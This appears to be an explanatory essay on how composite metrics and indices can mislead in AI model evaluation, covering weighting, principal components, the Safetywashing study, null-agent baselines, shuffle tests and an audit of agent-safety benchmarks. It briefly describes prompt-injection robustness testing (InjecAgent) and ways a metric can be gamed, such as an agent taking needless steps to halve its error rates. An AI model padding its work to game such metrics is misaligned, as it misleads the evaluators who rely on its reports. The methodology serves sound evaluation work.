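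Two versions of an index usually agree closely when they differ only in their weights. One test of the poverty index gave half the weight to one of its three dimensions and a quarter to each of the others, instead of a third to each. The correlations with other versions were all above 0.95, and its producers concluded that the index was quite robust to the choice of weights. But for a weighted average of three equally variable parts, this change gives a correlation of 0.94 even if the parts are uncorrelated, and if each pair of parts correlates at 0.5, it gives 0.98. The poverty index is more complicated than a weighted average, but correlations above 0.95 are roughly what the arithmetic predicts.

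Individual ranks can also change a lot between two highly correlated versions of an index. If two versions rank 100 models and correlate at 0.95, a model in the middle of the first ranking would move about ten places on average in the second. Ravallion gives an example from the World Bank's Doing Business Index, which ranked 183 countries. An alternative weighting correlated at 0.982 with the original, yet a country that ranked about 50th fell to about 80th. To a government, or a developer whose model is near the top of a leaderboard, the change in its own rank matters more than the correlation.

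An index also correlates with each of its parts. If five benchmarks are unrelated and equally variable, each correlates at 0.45 with their average because its own score makes up a fifth of that average. If they correlate at 0.5 with each other, each correlates at 0.77 with the average of all five but at 0.63 with the average of the other four. Researchers should therefore remove a benchmark from the overall score before reporting that it "predicts overall capability".

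### One ability or many overlapping causes

Many tests can correlate without all measuring the same thing. In the early 1900s, the psychologist Charles Spearman concluded from correlations among mental tests that they all measure a general ability. In his theory, each score is the sum of that ability and a skill specific to the test. His evidence was a regular pattern in the correlations, called a hierarchy, that a general ability would produce.

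Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice to show that other causes could produce the pattern too. A simplified version needs only three dice, one red, one blue and one green. Each throw of all three stands for a person who takes three tests:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | red + blue |
| 2 | blue + green |
| 3 | red + green |

Each pair of tests shares one of its two dice, so over many throws every pair correlates at 0.5. A single ability that accounted for half of the variance of each test would produce the same correlations, but here no die enters all three tests, and the dice don't influence each other. Thomson concluded that Spearman's evidence was consistent with a general ability and equally consistent with there being none.

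Thomson developed this into a theory in which the mind has very many small, independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them. If each test uses a random half of the bonds, any two tests have about half of their bonds in common and correlate at about 0.5. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, trace the idea back to 1914 and treat it as a serious alternative to Spearman's.

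For a language model, the bonds might be facts and skills that it learns in training. A larger model trained on more text learns more of nearly all of them, so its scores rise together even on tests that have little in common. The common cause in this case is the scale of training, not necessarily a single ability inside the model. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kearns that simple statistical models with a few underlying factors tend to track model size instead of specific abilities. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that language models with identical total scores can have very different strengths and weaknesses.

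### Capability scores from a principal component

Researchers who want a single score for general capability often derive the benchmark weights from the scores themselves. They standardise the scores and compute the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that varies most across models when the squared weights must add up to 1. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall with the others get larger weights than those whose scores don't.

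The method avoids arbitrary weights, but it weights scores by how strongly they correlate rather than by how important they are. Adding four more mathematics tests to a varied set would usually pull the component towards mathematics. Ravallion accepts the method only if all the parts measure the same underlying thing. If they are meant to measure different things, such as coding ability and honesty, there is no reason to give a score less weight because it correlates weakly with the others.

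People often cite the share of variance that the component explains as evidence of a general ability. If *k* benchmarks all correlate at *r*, that share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The share is 67% for the three dice tests, even though no die counts toward all three. A large share therefore shows only that the benchmarks correlate strongly on average.

### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

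The influential paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used a principal component to argue that many AI safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability, which would let a company present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models, from a half-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 to Mixtral 8x22B, and used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a capability score. They then reversed the safety benchmarks' scales where necessary, so that higher always meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score. The table gives some of their results.

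| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving chat answers that people like | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −0.28 |
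| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues counted around half of the safety benchmarks they studied as closely tied to capability. A benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether it was one of them. BBQ, which tests for social bias, has two kinds of question. Its correlation with capability was −0.37 on questions that leave the answer open and 0.77 on questions that supply enough information to answer. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

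The capability component explained 70.8% of the variance. The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, and if every pair were correlated at exactly that level, the component would explain 70%. The share therefore provides almost no information beyond the average correlation, and doesn't distinguish Spearman's explanation from Thomson's. It is too large to be an artefact of the method, because 12 unrelated benchmarks and 26 models would by chance produce a component that explained only about a fifth of the variance.

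Averaging matters more for judging what counts as a high correlation. Ren and colleagues offer the 0.675 as a yardstick, but it is a correlation between single benchmarks, while the capability score combines twelve. A new benchmark with a correlation of 0.675 with each of the twelve would have a correlation of about 0.81 with their average. By this rough standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench still look like ordinary capability benchmarks. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 0.62 and looks more distinct than it does when compared with 0.675.

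The models' wide range of capability also raises the correlations, as a wide range of body weights raised R² in biology. Suppose a safety benchmark correlates at 0.80 with capability across all the models. Among models with half the spread in capability, the correlation would be about 0.55 if the underlying relationship and noise stayed the same. A buyer choosing between models of similar capability could therefore learn quite a lot from the safety benchmark.

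The high correlation means that, among those 26 models, the more capable ones nearly always scored higher on TruthfulQA. So when a developer releases a more capable model with a higher score, that score is little evidence of any special work on truthfulness, whatever the cause of the correlation.

A high correlation between capability scores and scores on a safety benchmark can't show that the benchmark fails to measure safety. More capable models may really be better at avoiding false statements. Companies with more computing power may also spend more on safety training, which would link the two scores even if capability had no effect on safety. The correlation also doesn't apply directly to a comparison of two safety methods on the same model, where capability may hardly change. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed would help in principle, but argue that researchers tend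 to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

Researchers use QuALITY in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. These experiments need questions that a weak supervisor finds hard, so one would expect a high correlation between raw scores and capability. But whether a method of supervision works depends on how much it improves the supervisor's judgement, which the correlation doesn't measure.

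A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that produced random numbers would have a correlation near zero. The strongly negative correlation for WMDP comes from reversing the scale of a knowledge test. Models that know more about biology in general also know more about dangerous biology, so they score lower. WMDP is as closely tied to capability as QuALITY is, but a developer can't improve a model's WMDP score just by making the model more capable.

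Their clearest example is the Brier score, which is used to judge whether a model's confidence is justified. When applied to the model's chosen answers, it adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy at that level of confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24, or 0.24, even though its confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident model that is 100% confident and right 90% of the time gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10. The second term varies much more than the first, so it mostly determines how models compare. On MMLU, Brier scores correlated at 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone correlated at only 0.20.

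These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier and can change as training methods change. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI, an older benchmark, measured something distinct from capability in earlier models, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82.

### Averages over different kinds of cases

Accuracy on a single benchmark is also an average, in which each kind of case is weighted by its share of the test. Suppose 90% of the X-rays in a hospital's test set show common conditions and 10% show a rare one. A model that is right on 95% of the common cases and 50% of the rare ones has an accuracy of 90.5%. A second model that is right on 90% of the common cases and 80% of the rare ones has an accuracy of 89%. The first model would rank higher on a leaderboard, although it is wrong on half of the rare cases.

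Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports examples from research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by Olawale Salaudeen, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues. They found that a model that beats another on familiar data can also beat it on average in a new setting but do worse on a large share of cases there, although researchers have generally assumed that the better model stays better. Some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, where their average accuracy still looked good.

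A model can lead its rivals on average while trailing them on most patients. If it is 2 points behind on three-quarters of the patients and 10 points ahead on the rest, it leads by 1 point overall. The MIT team suggests that this happens because models rely on irrelevant clues. A model may learn to associate a mark on one hospital's X-rays with a disease, and then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the mark.

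Salaudeen's method for finding such cases, OODSelect, uses thousands of models trained on data from the first setting. It searches the second setting for cases that the models that were most accurate in the first setting tend to get wrong. The team separated these from cases that are simply hard to classify. A search over so many possible groups of patients would find some reversals by chance, so a group found this way needs to be checked on models that were not used in the search. Groups that doctors already recognise are easier to check. For example, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

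### What an index is good for

The averaging that makes indices agree is also the best reason to use them. If half of the variance of each benchmark comes from a shared ability and the rest is independent noise, a single benchmark correlates at 0.71 with that ability and an average of five correlates at 0.91. The average is therefore a better guide than any one test for a buyer who wants a rough measure of general capability. This holds only to the extent that the unshared half is noise. If it comes from separate skills that the buyer needs, averaging removes information about them.

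An index can also make a value judgement visible. Someone who picks a model by looking at nine separate scores has weighed them somehow, usually without writing down how. If the weights are published, other people can dispute them. The OECD handbook calls all weights value judgements but still accepts indices if their producers explain the choices and test how much they matter. In one method it describes, each expert divides a budget of points, such as 100, among the parts of the index. In a later publication, the OECD defends its own narrowly defined indices as the best way to summarise qualitative information, but concedes that users often misread them because they can't see how the numbers were made.

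Publishing an index's weights doesn't guarantee a debate about them. The Human Development Index gave equal weight to health, education and income when it began in 1990, and still did two decades later. Ravallion doubted that the first choice had happened to be right, and suggested basing the weights on the index's purpose. If a business index exists because regulation is thought to slow growth, its weights could come from a study of which regulations do. A company choosing a coding model could likewise check which benchmarks best predict how often its engineers accept a model's work. With only a dozen models and closely correlated benchmarks, the estimated weights would be very uncertain, but the company would know what they were meant to predict.

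## How to test a composite against its components

An evaluator who has the raw counts can test a composite metric by component-wise baselining, which means comparing each component, as well as the combined score, with what chance, a constant policy or shuffled data would give. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Write out the formula and mark any component that enters both sides of a comparison.
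2. Report every component with its standard error.
3. Score chance and a few constant policies on each component and on the whole.
4. Split differences between models, or changes over time, into the part that each component contributes.
5. Shuffle the components between models and recalculate the metric.
6. Recalculate it on the cases that all the models have in common.
7. If results are missing, recalculate it twice, once with the best possible values in the gaps and once with the worst.

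Few metrics need all seven tests. Sometimes writing out the formula is enough to show that the trend had to follow from the arithmetic, and a table of the components often shows that only one of them changed.

### Agents that do nothing

For an AI agent, the simplest constant policy is to do nothing. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, checks the final state of a database and sometimes looks for certain text in the agent's reply. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay as it is, and an agent that ignores the customer also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run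 passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or about 4%.

In the 2025 figures, an agent that does nothing averages 22% across the two domains. An agent that scores 50% in both beats the do-nothing agent by 12 percentage points in the airline domain and 44 in the retail domain, so each domain needs its own baseline.

Trivial policies can also expose faults in an experiment. For *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), researchers trained controllers to decide when an agent should act and when it should hand the task over. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the controllers chose the handover at all 6,771 decisions. The researchers then found that no other action could score above zero. The benchmark scores only runs that the agent or the user has ended, and the researchers had cut their runs short. Only a handover, which ends the run by itself, could still be scored. They set the result aside because it could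 not show whether the controllers could choose well. Scoring each action as a constant policy beforehand would have revealed the problem.

*StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online shop, builds trivial policies into its scale by first running six scripted policies on every task. One does nothing, one attends but never acts, one ships everything without deciding anything, two follow sensible rules, and one tries every loophole that the designers have closed. The shop's growth under the policy that attends but never acts is the zero point, and the distance from there to the best script's result sets the scale. If the script that ships everything does nearly as well as the sensible ones, the designers rebalance the task, because the score would then reward activity instead of judgement. The script that tries the loopholes has to score below the other five.

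In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) run a null agent before automatically tuning prompts against a metric. Tuning makes this check more urgent, because an optimiser will find whatever the metric happens to reward.

### Splitting a difference with logarithms

When a metric only multiplies and divides its components, logarithms split the difference between two models exactly into one term per component. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, do this for correct answers per 1,000 tokens:

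$$E = 1000 \times \frac{c \times q}{T}$$

Here *c* is the share of runs that finish within the token limit, *q* is the share of finished runs that are correct, and *T* is the mean number of tokens per run. For two models,

$$\ln\frac{E_2}{E_1} = \ln\frac{c_2}{c_1} + \ln\frac{q_2}{q_1} - \ln\frac{T_2}{T_1}$$

The next table applies this to two models on CogniLoad, a reasoning benchmark in which a model must keep track of people whose clothes, music and other attributes keep changing.

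| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contribution to the log difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished within the limit | 98% | 77% | −0.24 |
| Correct when finished | 91% | 97% | +0.06 |
| Mean tokens per run | 5,869 | 14,416 | −0.90 |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.153 | 0.052 | −1.07 |

The three contributions add up to −1.08 because the published figures are rounded. Gemini's efficiency is about a third of o3's, although Gemini is more often right when it finishes. Length accounts for 84% of the difference and unfinished runs for 22%, while Gemini's better reasoning offsets 6%.

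Kaiser and colleagues describe unfinished runs as the main loss for Gemini, but in their figures length contributes almost four times as much. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a run that hits the token limit is also very long. The limit was 32,768 tokens for input and output together, so the 23% of runs that Gemini didn't finish could account for up to about half of its mean length. The split is arithmetically exact but doesn't isolate causes, which is why Kaiser and colleagues call their protocol an accounting tool.

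Checking the components also suggests a different interpretation of another of their findings. Across six pairs of benchmarks, efficiency rankings agreed better than accuracy rankings did, with median rank correlations of 0.64 for efficiency and 0.34 for accuracy. For one pair, CogniLoad and ProofWriter (a benchmark of logical proofs), one of their tables also gives the correlation for length. Over 14 models it was 0.62, compared with 0.68 for efficiency and 0.37 for accuracy. On that pair, much of the agreement in efficiency seems to come from some models writing more than others on both benchmarks, so it may not show that efficiency is a more stable trait than accuracy.

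### An invented audit

The numbers in this table are invented. Six AI agents attempt the same 200 office tasks, and each completes about 150. The logs record how many steps each agent took, how many of its calls to other software failed, and how often it broke a company rule.

| Agent | Steps | Failed calls | Rule breaches | Failed calls per 1,000 steps | Breaches per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
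| A | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 8,000 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| E | 8,000 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| F | 8,000 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

The two rates have a correlation of 0.85, which is significantly different from 0 by a standard test (p = 0.03). An evaluator might conclude that agents which are careless with software are careless with rules too.

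Both rates divide by the number of steps, which varies fourfold, while the other components vary twofold. If mistakes occur independently, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, or about 9 for a count of 80 and 4 for a count of 20. The raw counts of failed calls and breaches have a correlation of only 0.33.

An agent can also lower both rates by taking needless steps. If it reread the same file after every step, it would double its steps and halve both rates while making exactly as many mistakes. Steps also account for the whole difference in rates between agents A and D. D's rates are a quarter of A's, a log difference of −1.39, but the two agents have the same counts of failed calls and breaches.

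To test the correlation itself, an evaluator can keep the six agents' step counts fixed, randomly shuffle the counts of failed calls among the agents, and then shuffle the counts of breaches separately. The evaluator then divides each agent's two new counts by its steps and calculates the correlation between the resulting rates. The rates still share steps as a component, as in the real data, but any link between failed calls and breaches is gone. Shuffling the finished rates instead would destroy the artefact that the test is supposed to measure.

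Each count has three high and three low values, so there are 20 ways to assign the failed calls and 20 ways to assign the breaches, or 400 combinations. Their correlations average 0.74, close to the 0.76 that Pearson's approximation gives for unrelated components, and none is below 0.43. In 166 combinations (42%), the correlation is at least as high as the observed 0.85. Even a perfect correlation would not have been significant at the 5% level, because 22 combinations (5.5%) produce one.

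The agents all attempted the same tasks and no logs are missing, so the last two steps of the procedure change nothing. The correlation between the rates is not evidence that the two kinds of mistake go together, or that they are unrelated. Controlling for the agents' step counts gives a partial correlation of 0.5 between failed calls and breaches, which, with only six agents, is not distinguishable from 0 (p = 0.39). The evaluator should drop the claim about carelessness and report mistakes per task, since every agent had the same 200 tasks.

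An auditor can often run the test even with only published rates. For some of their biological data, O'Meara and Beaulieu multiplied each rate by its time interval to recover the amount of change. They shuffled each dataset 100 times.

Williams, Lamont and He (2022), in *Dealing with ‘the spectre of "spurious" correlations'*, recommend a similar randomisation test for comparing X/Y with Z/Y. They subtract the correlation found in random data from the observed one, and accept a biological interpretation only if the difference is still significant. In the invented audit, the difference would be 0.85 − 0.74 = 0.11. The paper also applies the argument to the claim that seedlings from small seeds grow faster than seedlings from large ones. Relative growth is calculated using the original mass, so comparing it with seed size has the same problem as comparing gains with starting scores.

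### Choosing what to shuffle

The 42% depends on an assumption that someone could reasonably reject. Shuffling the counts separately from the steps treats the number of failed calls as unrelated to the number of steps. But if each agent has a natural failure rate, the computed rates should be shuffled instead. Shuffling the six breach rates among the agents while keeping the failure rates fixed gives correlations that average 0. Only 1 arrangement in 45 reaches 0.85, the highest correlation these rates can produce. The same table therefore gives a p-value of 0.42 or 0.02, depending on the null model.

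Agents D, E and F took four times as many steps as the others. If both groups had similar natural rates, these three would have made about four times as many mistakes. Instead, they averaged 67 failed calls compared with 53 for the others, and 27 breaches compared with 33. The first null model fits these data better, although six agents are too few to rule out the second. In real logs, counts often grow with steps but less than proportionally, in which case neither null model is right. An evaluator could then estimate how each count grows with steps and simulate data with that growth but no other link between the two kinds of mistake.

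Shuffling a variable usually breaks more than the link under test. *Resampling-based methods for biologists* explains this for regressions with several predictors, where shuffling one predictor to remove its link with the outcome also removes its links with the other predictors. The same guide notes that simple resampling requires independent cases. Language models often fail this requirement, because several may come from one developer or be versions of one another. (The biologists who argued about invariant ratios had a related dispute over which random numbers made a fair comparison.)

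One way to handle related models is to shuffle only within groups. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compares internal measurements of 21 models with their transfer scores. One measurement, ANC, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those scores. Shuffling the scores freely across all models gave a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling only within model families gave 0.405. ANC may distinguish one family from another, but this result gives no evidence that it can distinguish models within a family. Another measurement, ILO, passed both tests, with a within-family p-value of 0.014. A buyer choosing between families needs the result of the free shuffle, while a developer comparing versions of one model needs the within-family result.

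Other evaluations keep the test questions intact and shuffle only the models' names. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of their code, shuffles the model names attached to the solutions within each cell of the experiment, then checks whether the real spread between models exceeds the shuffled spread. *Measured or Real?* (2026) uses the same idea to test a statistical method. It randomly reassigns the models' scores on each question, which makes all the models equal, then uses the method to look for differences between them. The method should falsely detect a difference in 5% of these datasets. Over 200 shuffles of each of four benchmarks, it did so in 5% to 7%, which is within the margin of error.

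### Matched cases and missing ones

Shuffling doesn't help if the scoring software makes different errors in the conditions a study compares. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and used automatic scoring to detect unsupported claims in the replies. On a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 against labels from another language model, which most researchers would accept. But the false positive rate, the share of acceptable replies it wrongly marked as unsupported, ranged from 3% to 33% depending on how the prompt was worded.

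The measured difference between two prompts includes the difference between their net scoring errors. To measure this, Crayton had the second model label replies to several prompts for the same 300 combinations of model and question. By automatic scoring, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral prompt. With the second model's labels, the increase was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A more forceful prompt still had a clear effect, though it shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0. The second model can also make mistakes, and nobody checked its labels against human labels, so the corrected figures are provisional.

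Matching sometimes requires more than one system. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared automatic metrics with human ratings of a single question-answering system on 96 questions. One metric, meant to measure whether the system retrieved the right documents, correlated at nearly 0.7 with ratings of the final answers. Brabant doubts that document retrieval alone explains such a strong correlation. The metric may also have picked up how easy each question was. A metric that measured only easiness would also correlate with the ratings, but it would be useless for comparing systems because it would give them all the same score. With two or more systems, an evaluator can hold difficulty constant by calculating the correlation across systems separately for each question.

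Missing results call for bounds. If a share *v* of a model's outputs is valid and the success rate among those is *s*, then the success rate over all cases lies between

$$vs \quad\text{and}\quad vs + (1-v)$$

The lower bound on the success rate counts every missing case as a failure, and the upper bound counts every one as a success. If 90% of outputs are valid and 80% of those succeed, the success rate over all cases is between 72% and 82%. If two models' ranges overlap, their order may depend on the unscored cases.

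### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, from July 2026, applies most of these checks to published benchmarks. It tests whether the safety score from one benchmark can stand in for the score from another, because a developer choosing a model for an agent may look at only one. The researchers ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using each benchmark's official scoring software.

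In R-Judge, the first of the four, a model reads records of agent runs and labels each one safe or unsafe. Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe runs from unsafe ones to some degree.

Among the models above the line, o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe runs but missed many unsafe ones, so its F1 was 0.702, barely better than the constant policy's. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of the safe runs because it answered "unsafe" almost every time, yet its F1, calculated from its published rates, is also about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, another name for macro recall, separates the two models, with 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, barely above the constant policy's 0.50.

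Whether R-Judge measures safety or just general knowledge also depends on the choice of metric. The table gives rank correlations with MMLU over 20 models.

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 |
| Share of unsafe runs recognised | +0.40 |
| Share of safe runs recognised (specificity) | +0.16 |

On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlates more strongly with capability than either of the two rates it averages. This is probably not an artefact. A model that is quick to answer "unsafe" does well on one rate and badly on the other, so averaging largely cancels this tendency and makes the composite more informative than either rate about the ability to tell safe runs from unsafe ones. Someone might conclude that R-Judge is unrelated to capability from specificity alone, or the opposite from F1 alone.

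AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, with less counting as safer. Over the first seven models, AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of −0.64 with specificity on R-Judge, which suggested a trade-off between refusing harm and recognising harmless behaviour. Over 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation for all 18 also ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out, so the absence of a trade-off is not well established either.

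AgentHarm's score also combines two outcomes, counting an agent as safe if it refuses a harmful task or if it tries and fails. Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89, and the worst specificity on R-Judge. Reporting refusals and failed attempts separately would help show how much of the 0.89 comes from caution.

The third benchmark, InjecAgent, tests whether agents resist instructions planted in the material they read. Its robustness rate covers only valid outputs, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%. More capable models tended to produce more valid outputs, so the excluded outputs were not a random sample, and the researchers calculated bounds for every model.

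| Model | Valid outputs | Robustness among valid outputs | Bounds over all 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | 31.9% | 12.3% to 73.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.3% | 31.2% | 26.3% to 42.0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

The two Llama models look equally robust by the published rate, but the smaller one could be much more or much less robust than the larger, depending on what the missing outputs would have been. o3-mini is more robust than both in every case. The researchers repeated their later analyses with the missing cases counted each way, and none of their qualitative conclusions changed.

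The researchers tested whether the three benchmarks share an underlying factor that might deserve the name "safety". They ran a rank-based principal component analysis of 18 models' scores on those benchmarks plus MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The first component explained 40.8% of the variance, compared with the roughly 34% it typically explains when the five columns of scores are shuffled. A test that keeps only factors stronger than those in random data retained none.

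The closest agreement was between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests. After adjustment for MMLU and GPQA scores, the two had a correlation of 0.72 over 19 models. Two other models had no valid AgentHarm score. When the researchers tried every possible pair of values for them, the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. They interpreted the correlation as agreement between two tests of the same behaviour, not as evidence of general safety. After the same adjustment, none of the three benchmarks had a detectable association with success on ordinary customer-service tasks.

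Only 18 models completed all three benchmarks, and only five completed a fourth, AgentDojo. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.62 or stronger, so the missing associations may have been too weak to detect. Each model ran once per benchmark. The researchers planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory. The constant policy's F1 is the most certain result because it follows from the 301 unsafe records and doesn't depend on any model.

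### When a composite should be the headline

A report can lead with a composite metric if someone has a decision to make that depends on it. Correct answers per 1,000 tokens suits a user who has a fixed token budget and an endless supply of questions, and who can discard wrong answers effortlessly. In the CogniLoad results of Kaiser and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scores 0.126 on this metric and o4-mini scores 0.123, so that user should slightly prefer the Llama model. But the Llama model answers 58% of the questions correctly and o4-mini answers 76%, so anyone who needs each question answered correctly should choose o4-mini. A report that leads with the ratio should therefore state which of these users it is for.

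The weights in a composite also need to be justified. *UtilityBench* (2026) scores models by how serious their errors are, using a seriousness scale. It compared seriousness scores from language models with scores from people. The two might correlate simply because both rate certain broad categories as more serious. To test for this, the paper shuffled the language models' scores within each category 9,999 times, and no shuffle matched the observed correlation. Counting the real arrangement as one of 10,000 gives a p-value of 0.0001. This supports using language models to apply the human scale to individual cases. It doesn't show that the people who supplied the scores have the same priorities as those who use the ranking. A hospital, for example, would have to check this before adopting it.

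The components belong next to the composite score, even when the score has a clear purpose and sound weights. Kaiser and colleagues ask for five numbers in any report on reasoning efficiency: accuracy, correct answers per 1,000 tokens, mean length, the share of runs finished and the share of finished runs that are correct. Evaluators already collect the data for all five. In an example from Grynets and colleagues, a configuration change improved a system's classification of user requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, reduced it by 3.4 points in a second and had no effect in a third. Reporting only the average gain of 0.4 points would hide the loss in the second deployment, where the team should reject the change.
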